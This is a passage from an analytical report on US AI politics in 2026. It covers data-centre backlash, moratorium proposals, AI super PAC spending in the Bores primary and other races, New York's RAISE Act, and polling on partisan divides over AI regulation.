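Water use varies too much between data centres for any general claim about it to be accurate. Virginia's legislative auditors found that 83 per cent of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building. Most used less than 10 million gallons a year, or about 27,000 a day. But a large Meta site in Georgia used as much as 500,000 gallons a day. In Marysville, Ohio, where a drought had lowered the reservoir, an official estimated that two data centres took around 10 per cent of the city's daily water capacity. WVXU's *As data centers boom in Ohio, local communities are watching their water* (2025) reports all these figures.

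A data centre's water use depends heavily on its cooling system, because some sites evaporate water while others circulate it in a closed loop. Hinojosa's complaint that data centres were "guzzling up all our water" was an exaggeration. The Kansas limit fits the evidence better, since it applies only to heavy users. Residents often cannot tell which cooling system a new site will use. Ohio does not require data centres to disclose their water use, and fewer than a third track it, according to a report by the Alliance for the Great Lakes.

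The claim about electricity bills has better support, at least in the region served by the grid operator PJM, which covers 13 states including Ohio. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to customers. UA.News, citing Fortune, reports that the price PJM pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day in 2024–25 to $329.17 in 2026–27. PJM's independent monitor attributed 63 per cent of the increase in the 2025–26 auction to data centres. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis estimated the effect at about $16 a month for an average Ohio household. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes that data centres are to blame.

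An extra $16 a month is a real cost, but much less than the doubling that one survey respondent described. A local ban is a poor remedy because PJM's prices depend largely on demand across a wide area, so a data centre that moves from one Ohio town to the next can raise the same bills. Charging developers for new power plants and lines would address the cost more directly. The PJM figures are of little use for judging Texas, which runs a separate grid with different rules.

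Noise is harder to assess because the debate has consisted mostly of residents' fears and company assurances, with few measurements for comparing sites fairly. Danielle Fletcher, who lives in rural southern Ohio, feared that a data centre planned across the street would disturb the quiet of her home. An industry representative replied in WVXU's *Ohio towns are pushing back against data centers* (2026) that data centres obey noise regulations. That assurance means little in Fletcher's township, which has few or no zoning rules for them. Sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so fans or gas turbines could plausibly disturb someone across the street, but not someone at Gerber's campground 15 miles away.

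The industry's own figures need checking too. An audit paid for by its trade association credited data centres with $931 million in Ohio state and local taxes in 2023. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation put the 2024 total at over $1 billion, but only $260 million of that came directly from data centres.

Some of the resulting policies helped residents get what they wanted, even where the arguments for them lacked rigour. A town that bans large data centres avoids their noise and water use. After the election, an industry group whose members include Vantage and Digital Realty published a pledge to pay for their own power and minimise water use. The pledge is voluntary, but it addresses the better-founded complaints.

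### From a local ban to total computing power

A local ban can reduce the risk from frontier AI only if it stops a project rather than moving it, and if the lost capacity slows the development of frontier models. The evidence so far is discouraging on both counts.

Developers can often build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites xAI, which met opposition in Memphis and then planned a $20 billion data centre across the state line in Mississippi. Companies may also look for sites abroad, and Trump threatened after the election to penalise those that did. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

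In early 2026 the council of Janesville, Wisconsin, was considering an 800-megawatt data-centre campus on a former General Motors site, according to Ballotpedia. In November voters backed a measure that lets them reject such a project there. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* puts the new data-centre capacity expected by 2027 at 38 gigawatts. If voters reject the campus and nobody builds it elsewhere, the loss would be about 2 per cent of that total. If companies added the 38 gigawatts evenly over two years, they would add 800 megawatts about every 15 days. If the developer finds another site within a year, the loss would last at most a year.

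Even together, local bans have had little effect. Tom's Hardware reports that over 300 of them had delayed three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, or about 6 per cent of the expected additions. The effect could grow as companies run out of willing towns, and the figure may exclude projects that developers never proposed. Data Center Watch's much larger totals include any project that opponents delayed, whether or not a ban caused the delay.

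Even a real shortage of data-centre capacity might not slow frontier AI. Most data-centre work supports ordinary cloud computing, although AI drives most new construction. A company short of capacity could cut back on less profitable services and keep training its best model. A 25-megawatt cap would hinder training more than running finished models, because training is easier at one large site. Replacing Janesville's 800 megawatts under such a cap would take more than 30 sites. But National Law Review predicts that bans would make existing data centres more valuable, which would help companies that already own large ones.

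The Sanders bill would close some of these gaps. A national moratorium would stop companies from avoiding restrictions by moving between states, and the bill would ban exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so this would be a near-total ban on exports of hardware for AI, though other countries could still buy chips made without American technology. The export ban addresses an objection raised in the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to the policy writer Anton Leicht, that a moratorium built on local grievances would leave out export controls.

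### Whether delay is worth having

One argument for delay is that AI is developing faster than government can respond. Sanders's office argued that a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". If frontier models are dangerous and legislators need time to write rules, even a few months could be valuable. Data centres are also easier to regulate than software, because a building that uses as much power as a city is easy for inspectors to find.

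Critics of a national pause disagree about what it would do. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object that "pausing data centers is pausing AI", and that limits on computing would not buy time for safety. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, an essay by someone who shares the senator's fears, predicts that a temporary moratorium would hardly slow AI. Its larger concern is that people will associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, and that the backlash will make more important rules harder to pass.

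Others think moratoriums target the wrong thing. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* and Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* both argue that a pause cannot replace rules for AI itself. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a similar point about public control. The writer Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but has spent years correcting claims about its environmental impact, sees the backlash as a chance to interest more people in AI, though he doubts it will help safety on its own.

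The critics are right that local bans give AI companies no reason to improve, since a ban applies equally to a company that tests its models carefully and one that does not test them at all. The federal bill would at least make safety rules a condition of building again, but it had little chance of passing. The measures that did pass contained no such condition. There is less evidence that the backlash has prevented better rules. While data centres were becoming a campaign issue, California passed its laws on AI auditors and members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act.

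## Campaign money, the RAISE Act and the 2026 elections

AI investors, executives and employees spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates for Congress, much of it through two rival networks of super PACs. The networks spent the most on a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where one supported and the other opposed the candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

### The RAISE Act

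Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly with a graduate degree in computer science, was the lead sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators passed it in June 2025 with votes from both parties. The version they passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish and follow a safety plan, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

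Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's SB 53. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it, so the new terms became law the following spring. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases, cut the largest fines to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

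Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* calls the RAISE Act "a relatively strong AI transparency bill". This description fits the final law, which requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but gives the state no general power to stop a release. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not yet bind any company when candidates and donors argued over it in 2026.

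### The Bores primary

Bores ran for the House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. He proposed mandatory independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch, which both went beyond his own law. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, made him its first target. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had not been close to leading the race when the network targeted him.

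Micah Lasher, a former aide to Nadler, was the favourite. Nadler and Hochul endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him. Lasher won on 23 June with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 11 per cent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

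Published accounts disagree about how much the AI networks spent on the race. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, gives a total of $21.3 million. Two trackers based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings help explain the difference: *Public First*, from the writer Molly White's project Citation Needed, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

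| Account | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, October | – | – | $21.3m |
| Citation Needed, October | $13.2m | $8.2m | $21.4m |
| NDTV Profit, November | $15m | $8m | $23m |
| Transformer's tracker, December | $15.03m | $8.16m | $23.2m |
| Transformer's article, June, all AI-linked groups | over $19m | over $8m | over $27m |

The first four rows differ almost entirely in their figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of the pro-regulation network Public First. The figure for spending against Bores barely changes, and Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) attributes all of it to Leading the Future's Democratic arm. The extra $1.8 million in the December data may come from late or amended reports, but it cannot come from later campaigning because the primary ended in June. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker uses both the notices that committees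 file soon after spending and their regular reports, so it may also have counted some payments twice. The two networks therefore spent between $21 million and $23 million. The June total is higher because it includes other groups, such as one funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen that spent $3.3 million supporting Bores.

AI groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as against him, and he still lost, but he had started well behind. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning was 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April and by four points or less in polls in May, close to the final margin. The attacks may have helped him by attracting press coverage and donations. They may also have cost him votes that his supporters' money then won back, and nobody can separate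 the two effects in a single race.

The result was also a poor test of whether Democratic voters wanted AI regulation, because Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres. He said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. Leading the Future helped defeat the author of the RAISE Act but did not gain an obvious ally in Lasher.

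### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future (2025) describes its aim as a "smart, clear, and consistent" national framework for AI. In practice it wants Congress to pre-empt stricter state laws. The network copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, backing friendly candidates in both parties, and a major bill the industry wanted then became law. Fairshake also spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Leading the Future apparently hoped Bores would serve as a similar warning.

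Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the group's purpose as backing candidates who want to regulate AI. Like its rival, Public First has an arm for each party, so Republican candidates don't have to accept help from a committee that also supports Democrats.

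| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Related non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m together | Anthropic, $40m to the non-profit, not for elections; Dario Amodei, $1m |

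The money did not follow party lines closely. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows $18.8 million spent for Republicans and $10.3 million for Democrats, not counting the campaign against Bores. Public First spent far more on Democrats than on Republicans, but most of its Democratic spending was for Bores. Excluding him, it spent about $2.4 million on Democrats and $6.5 million on Republicans, according to the October figures.

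Both networks claimed to have more money than their filings confirm. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced that they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but election records show about $81 million. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors, and some may have been pledges. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm, Andreessen Horowitz. This appears to count the same $50 million twice, because the lead committee's reported total of $75.1 million is too small to include both.

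The donors behind Public First's election spending are harder to identify. Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values had raised about $29.2 million by the end of September. Roughly 80 per cent came directly from Public First Action, according to figures in Transformer's tracker and its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Public First Action does not have to disclose who gave it that money.

Anthropic is Public First Action's best-known donor, but the company's money should not have paid for the campaign. Anthropic (2026) states that neither of its two $20 million gifts may be used to influence an election, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports a similar restriction on the first gift. The gifts can still help the group's election work indirectly, because a non-profit that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other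 money on elections. By late June, when Anthropic had announced only its first gift, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Voters could not find out who had given most of the money beyond Anthropic's gift.

Some Anthropic staff also gave their own money to Public First's lead super PAC. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and several employees gave between $250,000 and just under $1 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Critics suggest that Anthropic supports rules that would help its business, and the same suspicion applies to Leading the Future's donors, who would profit from lighter rules. OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections, but its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors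 on the industry side. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises that arrangement as well as the safety side's secrecy about its funding.

Leading the Future names most donors to its super PACs but may be concealing whom it pays. The Campaign Legal Center, a non-partisan watchdog, complained to the FEC in May 2026 that Think Big and American Mission had sent over $10.5 million to two companies formed on the same day. Neither company had a website, and both gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. The complaint alleges that they are shells that hide the firms making the advertisements. In an August filing, Think Big (2026) still listed one of the companies as the recipient of a $215,803 payment made in February.

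### Advertisements that leave out AI

Most of the advertising did not discuss AI policy. An advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down", and one for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon praised her for standing up to drug companies (News Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). Public First's Republican arm spent about $1 million supporting Maloy, who had introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks, and Think Big spent about $292,000 on Hoyle. In Texas, both networks also ran advertisements that never mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026).

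Leaving AI out of the advertisements makes sense for a group that mainly wants to influence the winner, because the candidate still knows who paid for them. Particle News explains that a Republican primary voter is more likely to respond to immigration or Trump than to a federal framework for AI. Leading the Future had a further reason, since praising the AI industry became risky as data centres grew unpopular. But voters who elect a candidate after seeing such advertisements have not endorsed any position on AI, so neither network can cite the result as evidence of public support for its policies.

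Gold compared Leading the Future's first two advertisements in December 2025. One supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". The other attacked Bores over AI regulation. WYSU (2026) reports that an advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws. That was a reasonable objection to the bill New York's legislature passed, but it weakened once Hochul brought the law close to California's.

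Leading the Future also attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. These attacks had nothing to do with the RAISE Act. They were also odd coming from this network, because American Mission had received $250,000 from a company apparently controlled by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

Public First discussed AI directly when it tried to influence a vote in Congress rather than an election. Currier quotes a press report on a $300,000 campaign in New Jersey that warned about AI scams and urged residents to ask Representative Josh Gottheimer to oppose a bill blocking state protections. Scams differ from the catastrophes that frontier laws address, but a law blocking state protections could affect protections against both, so the warning about scams did support opposing the bill.

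### Why the win rates mislead

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (about 85 per cent) had won when Bloomberg counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 (about 59 per cent) won. These rates reflect which candidates the networks chose more than how many votes their money moved.

Candidates in safe seats usually win regardless of who pays for their advertisements. By the Texas primaries in March, American Mission had spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican. Both had Trump's endorsement and won without a run-off. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that neither race was ever close. A network could raise its win rate by backing more candidates like these without changing any results.

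Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. His analysis, published five days before the vote, missed some late advertising, but the networks clearly avoided most of the seats that would decide control of Congress. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mainly on safe seats. Public First backed far fewer candidates than it had planned, as Carson had said in the summer that it would spend in 50 to 60 races.

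Seats that are safe in a general election can still be closely contested in a primary. Most of the networks' $50.7 million in primary spending went to races where the outcome was in doubt, but Bores's race alone accounted for about 42 per cent of the total. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future told reporters that money has more effect in primaries because candidates are less well known. This is plausible. Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who survived a Democratic challenger so narrowly that the money could have made the difference. Think Big spent over $1 million on Melissa Bean, who won a crowded Democratic primary in Illinois. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future claimed credit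 for Bean's victory and others, but a victory after heavy spending does not show that the spending caused it.

Republicans backed by the industry did badly in the few competitive general-election races. Two committees in the Leading the Future network spent about $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, each with more than $500,000 from American Mission, also lost. Voters may have disliked the industry's support, but Republicans were losing in many places for other reasons. The Straits Times' *US midterms* mentions the cost of living and the war in Iran.

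The networks' positions on AI explain little about the results, as the race in Florida's 25th district illustrates. Public First, the safety network, spent about $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican. Leading the Future, the industry network, had spent over $300,000 on Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in the primaries. Moskowitz won in November, but Democrats were also winning across the country.

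### Fear, access and backlash

Observers disagreed before the general election about whether the money was working. Fortune (2026) judged in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little in return. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center said the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. Fortune and Ghosh were partly answering different questions, because a donor can lose an election and still make legislators more cautious.

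There is some evidence that politicians fear the super PACs. Schleifer's *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War* describes candidates trying to stay out of the fight and one network pressing members of Congress to keep their distance from the other. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, accuses Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Neither article identifies a legislator who dropped a bill or changed a vote. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act weeks after Bores's defeat, so his loss did not deter everyone. Some legislators may have stayed quiet, but a decision not to propose a bill leaves little evidence.

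Access is likely to matter more, because a small group of friendly senators can delay a bill or insist on amendments. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election, reminding campaigners that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The network doesn't need its 41 winners to agree with it on everything if enough of them will listen to it when a bill reaches committee.

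But access does not guarantee support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. As governor he would lose power if Congress blocked state laws, so he had a strong reason to disagree. Representative Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received about $1.1 million in support, called for "federal guardrails" and said AI could "destroy our kids". His statement is vague enough to fit several bills, including some the industry might accept.

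The backlash against the industry's spending is easier to document. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days before 30 June, around the time of the Bores primary, and attributed the surge to anger over that spending. Brockman and his wife had already given Leading the Future $25 million, and he planned to give another $25 million. He dropped the second gift, which was larger than the amount the network had spent against Bores, after OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against him. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the network's super PACs, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

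A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, is a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded with support from technology workers. It campaigns for AI safety rules, workers' rights and limits on the influence of AI billionaires. It had less than $400,000 in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but by November it had spent over $1 million opposing Flint in Montana. It also opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and supported Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. The national swing to the Democrats could explain why Flint also lost, but it is a poor explanation for Gomez's defeat.

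Leading the Future may have spent little on contested races in the autumn because it had noticed the public mood. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress are now "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. Fairshake's experience partly supports him. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, and Brown won. Brown's 2024 defeat, which had made the strategy look so effective, came in a good year for Republicans, and that probably helped Fairshake more than its imitators realised.

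Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI Act of 2024, will enter the House in January 2027 with help from Public First. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, but neither man appears in Transformer's list of candidates on whom Jobs and Democracy PAC spent directly. Public First says it spent more than $63 million in total, while its two party arms reported about $26 million in direct election spending. The trackers therefore miss part of its activity, including grants like the one for Wiener.

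Wiener's and Rutinel's victories show that writing a state AI law need not end a political career, even though Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing Bores as a warning to others. They do not prove that Public First's money or an AI safety message won the seats, because Wiener ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco and Rutinel benefited from a strong year for his party. Safety advocates gain two legislators who have already negotiated state AI laws with the companies those laws would regulate.

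## How voters and members of Congress divide

Congress divides over AI more sharply than the public does. Democratic and Republican members mostly take opposite positions. Voters disagree too, but majorities in both parties share some of the same fears, and neither party has convinced most voters that it can handle AI.

### From a joint task force to opposing sides

In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, which published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of the year. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that all 24 members had co-sponsored the recommendations. Their agreement is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because party leaders chose the members and endorsing a recommendation is politically easier than voting to impose a duty on a company. Jacobson and colleagues suspected that weak state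 laws hid disagreements between the parties, and the task force's report may have hidden them too.

By June 2026, Anusha Mathur had classed nearly 70 per cent of Republicans in Congress as positive about AI and nearly 60 per cent of Democrats as critical, in a database for NOTUS. She usually classed members as critical if they had backed safeguards, for example by sponsoring a bill to preserve state AI rules, and as positive if they had called for deregulation. Fewer than 15 per cent of each party took the other party's usual view. The rest, including more than a quarter of the Democrats, were mixed.

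These labels cover much more than AI safety. Mathur's examples of a positive position include an article by Senator Mike Lee of Utah in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure, but a senator could support that and still want to require safety tests for frontier models. Her example of a critical statement was a warning about privacy from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. The database covers only 256 members (though her figures for each party add up to 255), fewer than half of Congress, because Mathur found too little material on the others. Members who speak about AI may hold firmer views than those who don't, so the split across all of Congress could be smaller. Since the database records a single moment, Mathur relies on members' memories for her account of how Congress changed.

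Mathur emailed every member to check her judgements. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. She then moved about a dozen Democrats to "mixed". One was Representative Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI, but after the email also praised the technology's "exciting" innovation. Without these changes, nearly 70 per cent of Democrats in the database would have been critical, about as many as the Republicans who were positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

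The objections show how Democrats wanted to appear in mid-2026, which may differ from how they would vote. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research centre, linked their caution to the industry's campaign money. Some Democrats also feared that the United States would fall behind China, as did many Republicans.

Some prominent politicians do not fit the pattern. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes Senator Hawley's proposals to bar children from AI chatbots and force AI companies to comply with safety measures. Senator Blackburn campaigned for governor of Tennessee on similar ideas. Vice President JD Vance, who had long favoured light regulation, began to advocate stronger restrictions. Representative Trahan, a Democrat, angered others in her party with a draft bill that would have limited state laws. Party therefore predicts a member's general attitude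 towards AI fairly well, but is less reliable for predicting votes on pre-emption or children's safety.

Ambition may explain some of these exceptions. Eddie Vale, a Democratic consultant, told NOTUS that politicians run "towards the light" when a new technology is in the news. House Republicans made Jay Obernolte their policy chair in 2026, and his predecessor praised his knowledge of AI. Expertise in a subject that few members understand can help a career in either party, even when it leads to a bill that many colleagues dislike.

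### Concern and regulation among voters

Most Americans worry about AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent of adults called it bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In an Associated Press and NORC poll the same month, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

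In another AP-NORC poll, covered by Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 53 per cent of adults were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact in September, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

The best evidence on support for regulating AI, as distinct from concern about it, comes from local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, using the same questions. Support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 per cent. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may explain the rise, though the researchers could not rule out other causes.

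Nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This probably overstates how many votes such a candidate would gain, because respondents did not have to weigh AI against prices or immigration.

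| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concern about AI** | | | |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk that people lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% |
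| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Highly concerned about environmental impact | about 67% | about 40% |
| **Weight in the election** | | | |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 (by preferred party in the midterms) | AI is very important to my vote | 54% | 34% |
| **Data centres** | | | |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | Oppose an AI data centre in my community | 85% | 55% |
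| **Regulation (local officials)** | | | |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |

The parties are furthest apart on AI where it affects issues they already argued about. The gap is 30 points on inequality and about 27 on the environment, but only 13 on whether people will become unable to make decisions without AI. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems. This pattern fits the argument of Jacobson and colleagues that a new issue becomes partisan when politicians link it to an old dispute. It also suggests that voters would more readily support a law against hacking by AI agents than one about data centres and the climate, at least at first.

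Fewer people worry about extinction, the fear most closely associated with frontier AI. Thirty-three per cent of adults saw a high risk of it, and the share was 16 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Politicians who argue for frontier rules mainly by warning of extinction are therefore relying on a minority view in both parties, though the minority is large for so extreme a claim.

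Opinion about AI's effect on inequality may have become more partisan within a year. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, more than 4 in 10 in each party expected AI to widen the income gap, with no real difference between the parties. The ABC poll the following October found a 30-point difference between them. Part of that difference could come from the wording, because Fox News asked what AI would do to incomes over five years, while ABC asked how great the risk was.

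Among local officials, the partisan gap in support for AI regulation halved from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023, as most Republicans came to support it. Hatz and colleagues found that officials from the two parties expected similar effects from AI but differed more over how to respond. Democrats more strongly supported specific measures, including audits of hiring software and rules to make AI systems safe and fair. Similarly, Democratic and Republican state legislators reported similar levels of concern in 2021, but Democrats were much more likely to want formal regulation. Both surveys predate Trump's return to the White House, so they do not measure how his enthusiasm for the industry has affected Republican politicians outside Washington.

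The partisan gap on AI is much larger in Congress than among voters. In the NOTUS database, the share of members critical of AI was about 45 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. In the ABC poll, the parties' supporters were 16 points apart on whether AI was bad for society. A politician's record and a poll answer measure different things, and legislators usually hold more consistent views than voters do. But Republican members of Congress were clearly more favourable to AI than Republican voters, who split almost evenly.

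### Who should make the rules

In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid advancement, but voters were divided over who should oversee it. Some 61 per cent chose a part of government (26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president), while 28 per cent chose the technology industry. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

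Fox News reported that men and voters over 65 tended to prefer oversight by Congress, while women and younger voters were more inclined to leave it to the industry. The younger voters' answers are surprising because this group was also among the most likely to want a slower pace. They may trust politicians even less than they trust companies, or think that only the companies understand the technology.

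This lack of trust helps opponents of regulation. A member of Congress who votes against an AI bill can say that most voters do not want Congress in charge, even though most do want AI regulated. The Annenberg survey of early 2025 found more support for federal leadership, at 52 per cent, perhaps because the phrase "the federal government" reminds people less directly of Congress. People can use either result to argue about pre-emption, so neither settles what voters want.

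### Whether voters follow their leaders

The party gaps in these polls give only rough evidence of whether voters are following partisan cues on AI. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of respondents that Trump supports an AI rule, telling the rest nothing, and comparing their answers. Because the groups would be random, any large difference between them would probably be due to the cue. Hatz and colleagues cite research on other polarised subjects suggesting that people tend to follow their party's leaders and pay less attention to the arguments.

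Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) summarises an October CNBC poll of voters. Among those who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, nearly 55 per cent wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 per cent favoured a pause. The majority view is closer to Trump's position, but it still includes regulation by Congress.

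The president seems to have persuaded few people on data centres. Only 29 per cent of MAGA supporters would accept one within 10 miles of their home, and 40 per cent would oppose it. Support among all Republicans and Republican-leaning voters was only about five points lower, at 24 per cent, and some of that difference could be chance.

His influence may appear as indifference instead. Pew asked voters how they felt about leaders who support building data centres nearby. Democratic voters disliked such leaders by 75 per cent to 5. Republican voters also disliked them, by 44 to 14, but 42 per cent had no feeling either way. Some Republicans who would not want a data centre nearby may still be unwilling to hold it against their leaders for supporting one.

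Cues from party leaders may also influence voters more on distant questions than on nearby buildings. In a September poll by the New York Times and Siena University, people who had voted Republican in 2024 narrowly supported building AI data centres in the United States, by 49 per cent to 47, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll, Republicans opposed building them in their own community by 55 per cent to 39. The polls used different samples, and people often oppose living near buildings they consider useful. But if distance makes voters more willing to follow a leader, rules for frontier models could polarise more easily than data centres, because few voters will see how a company tests a model.

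### Neither party owns the issue

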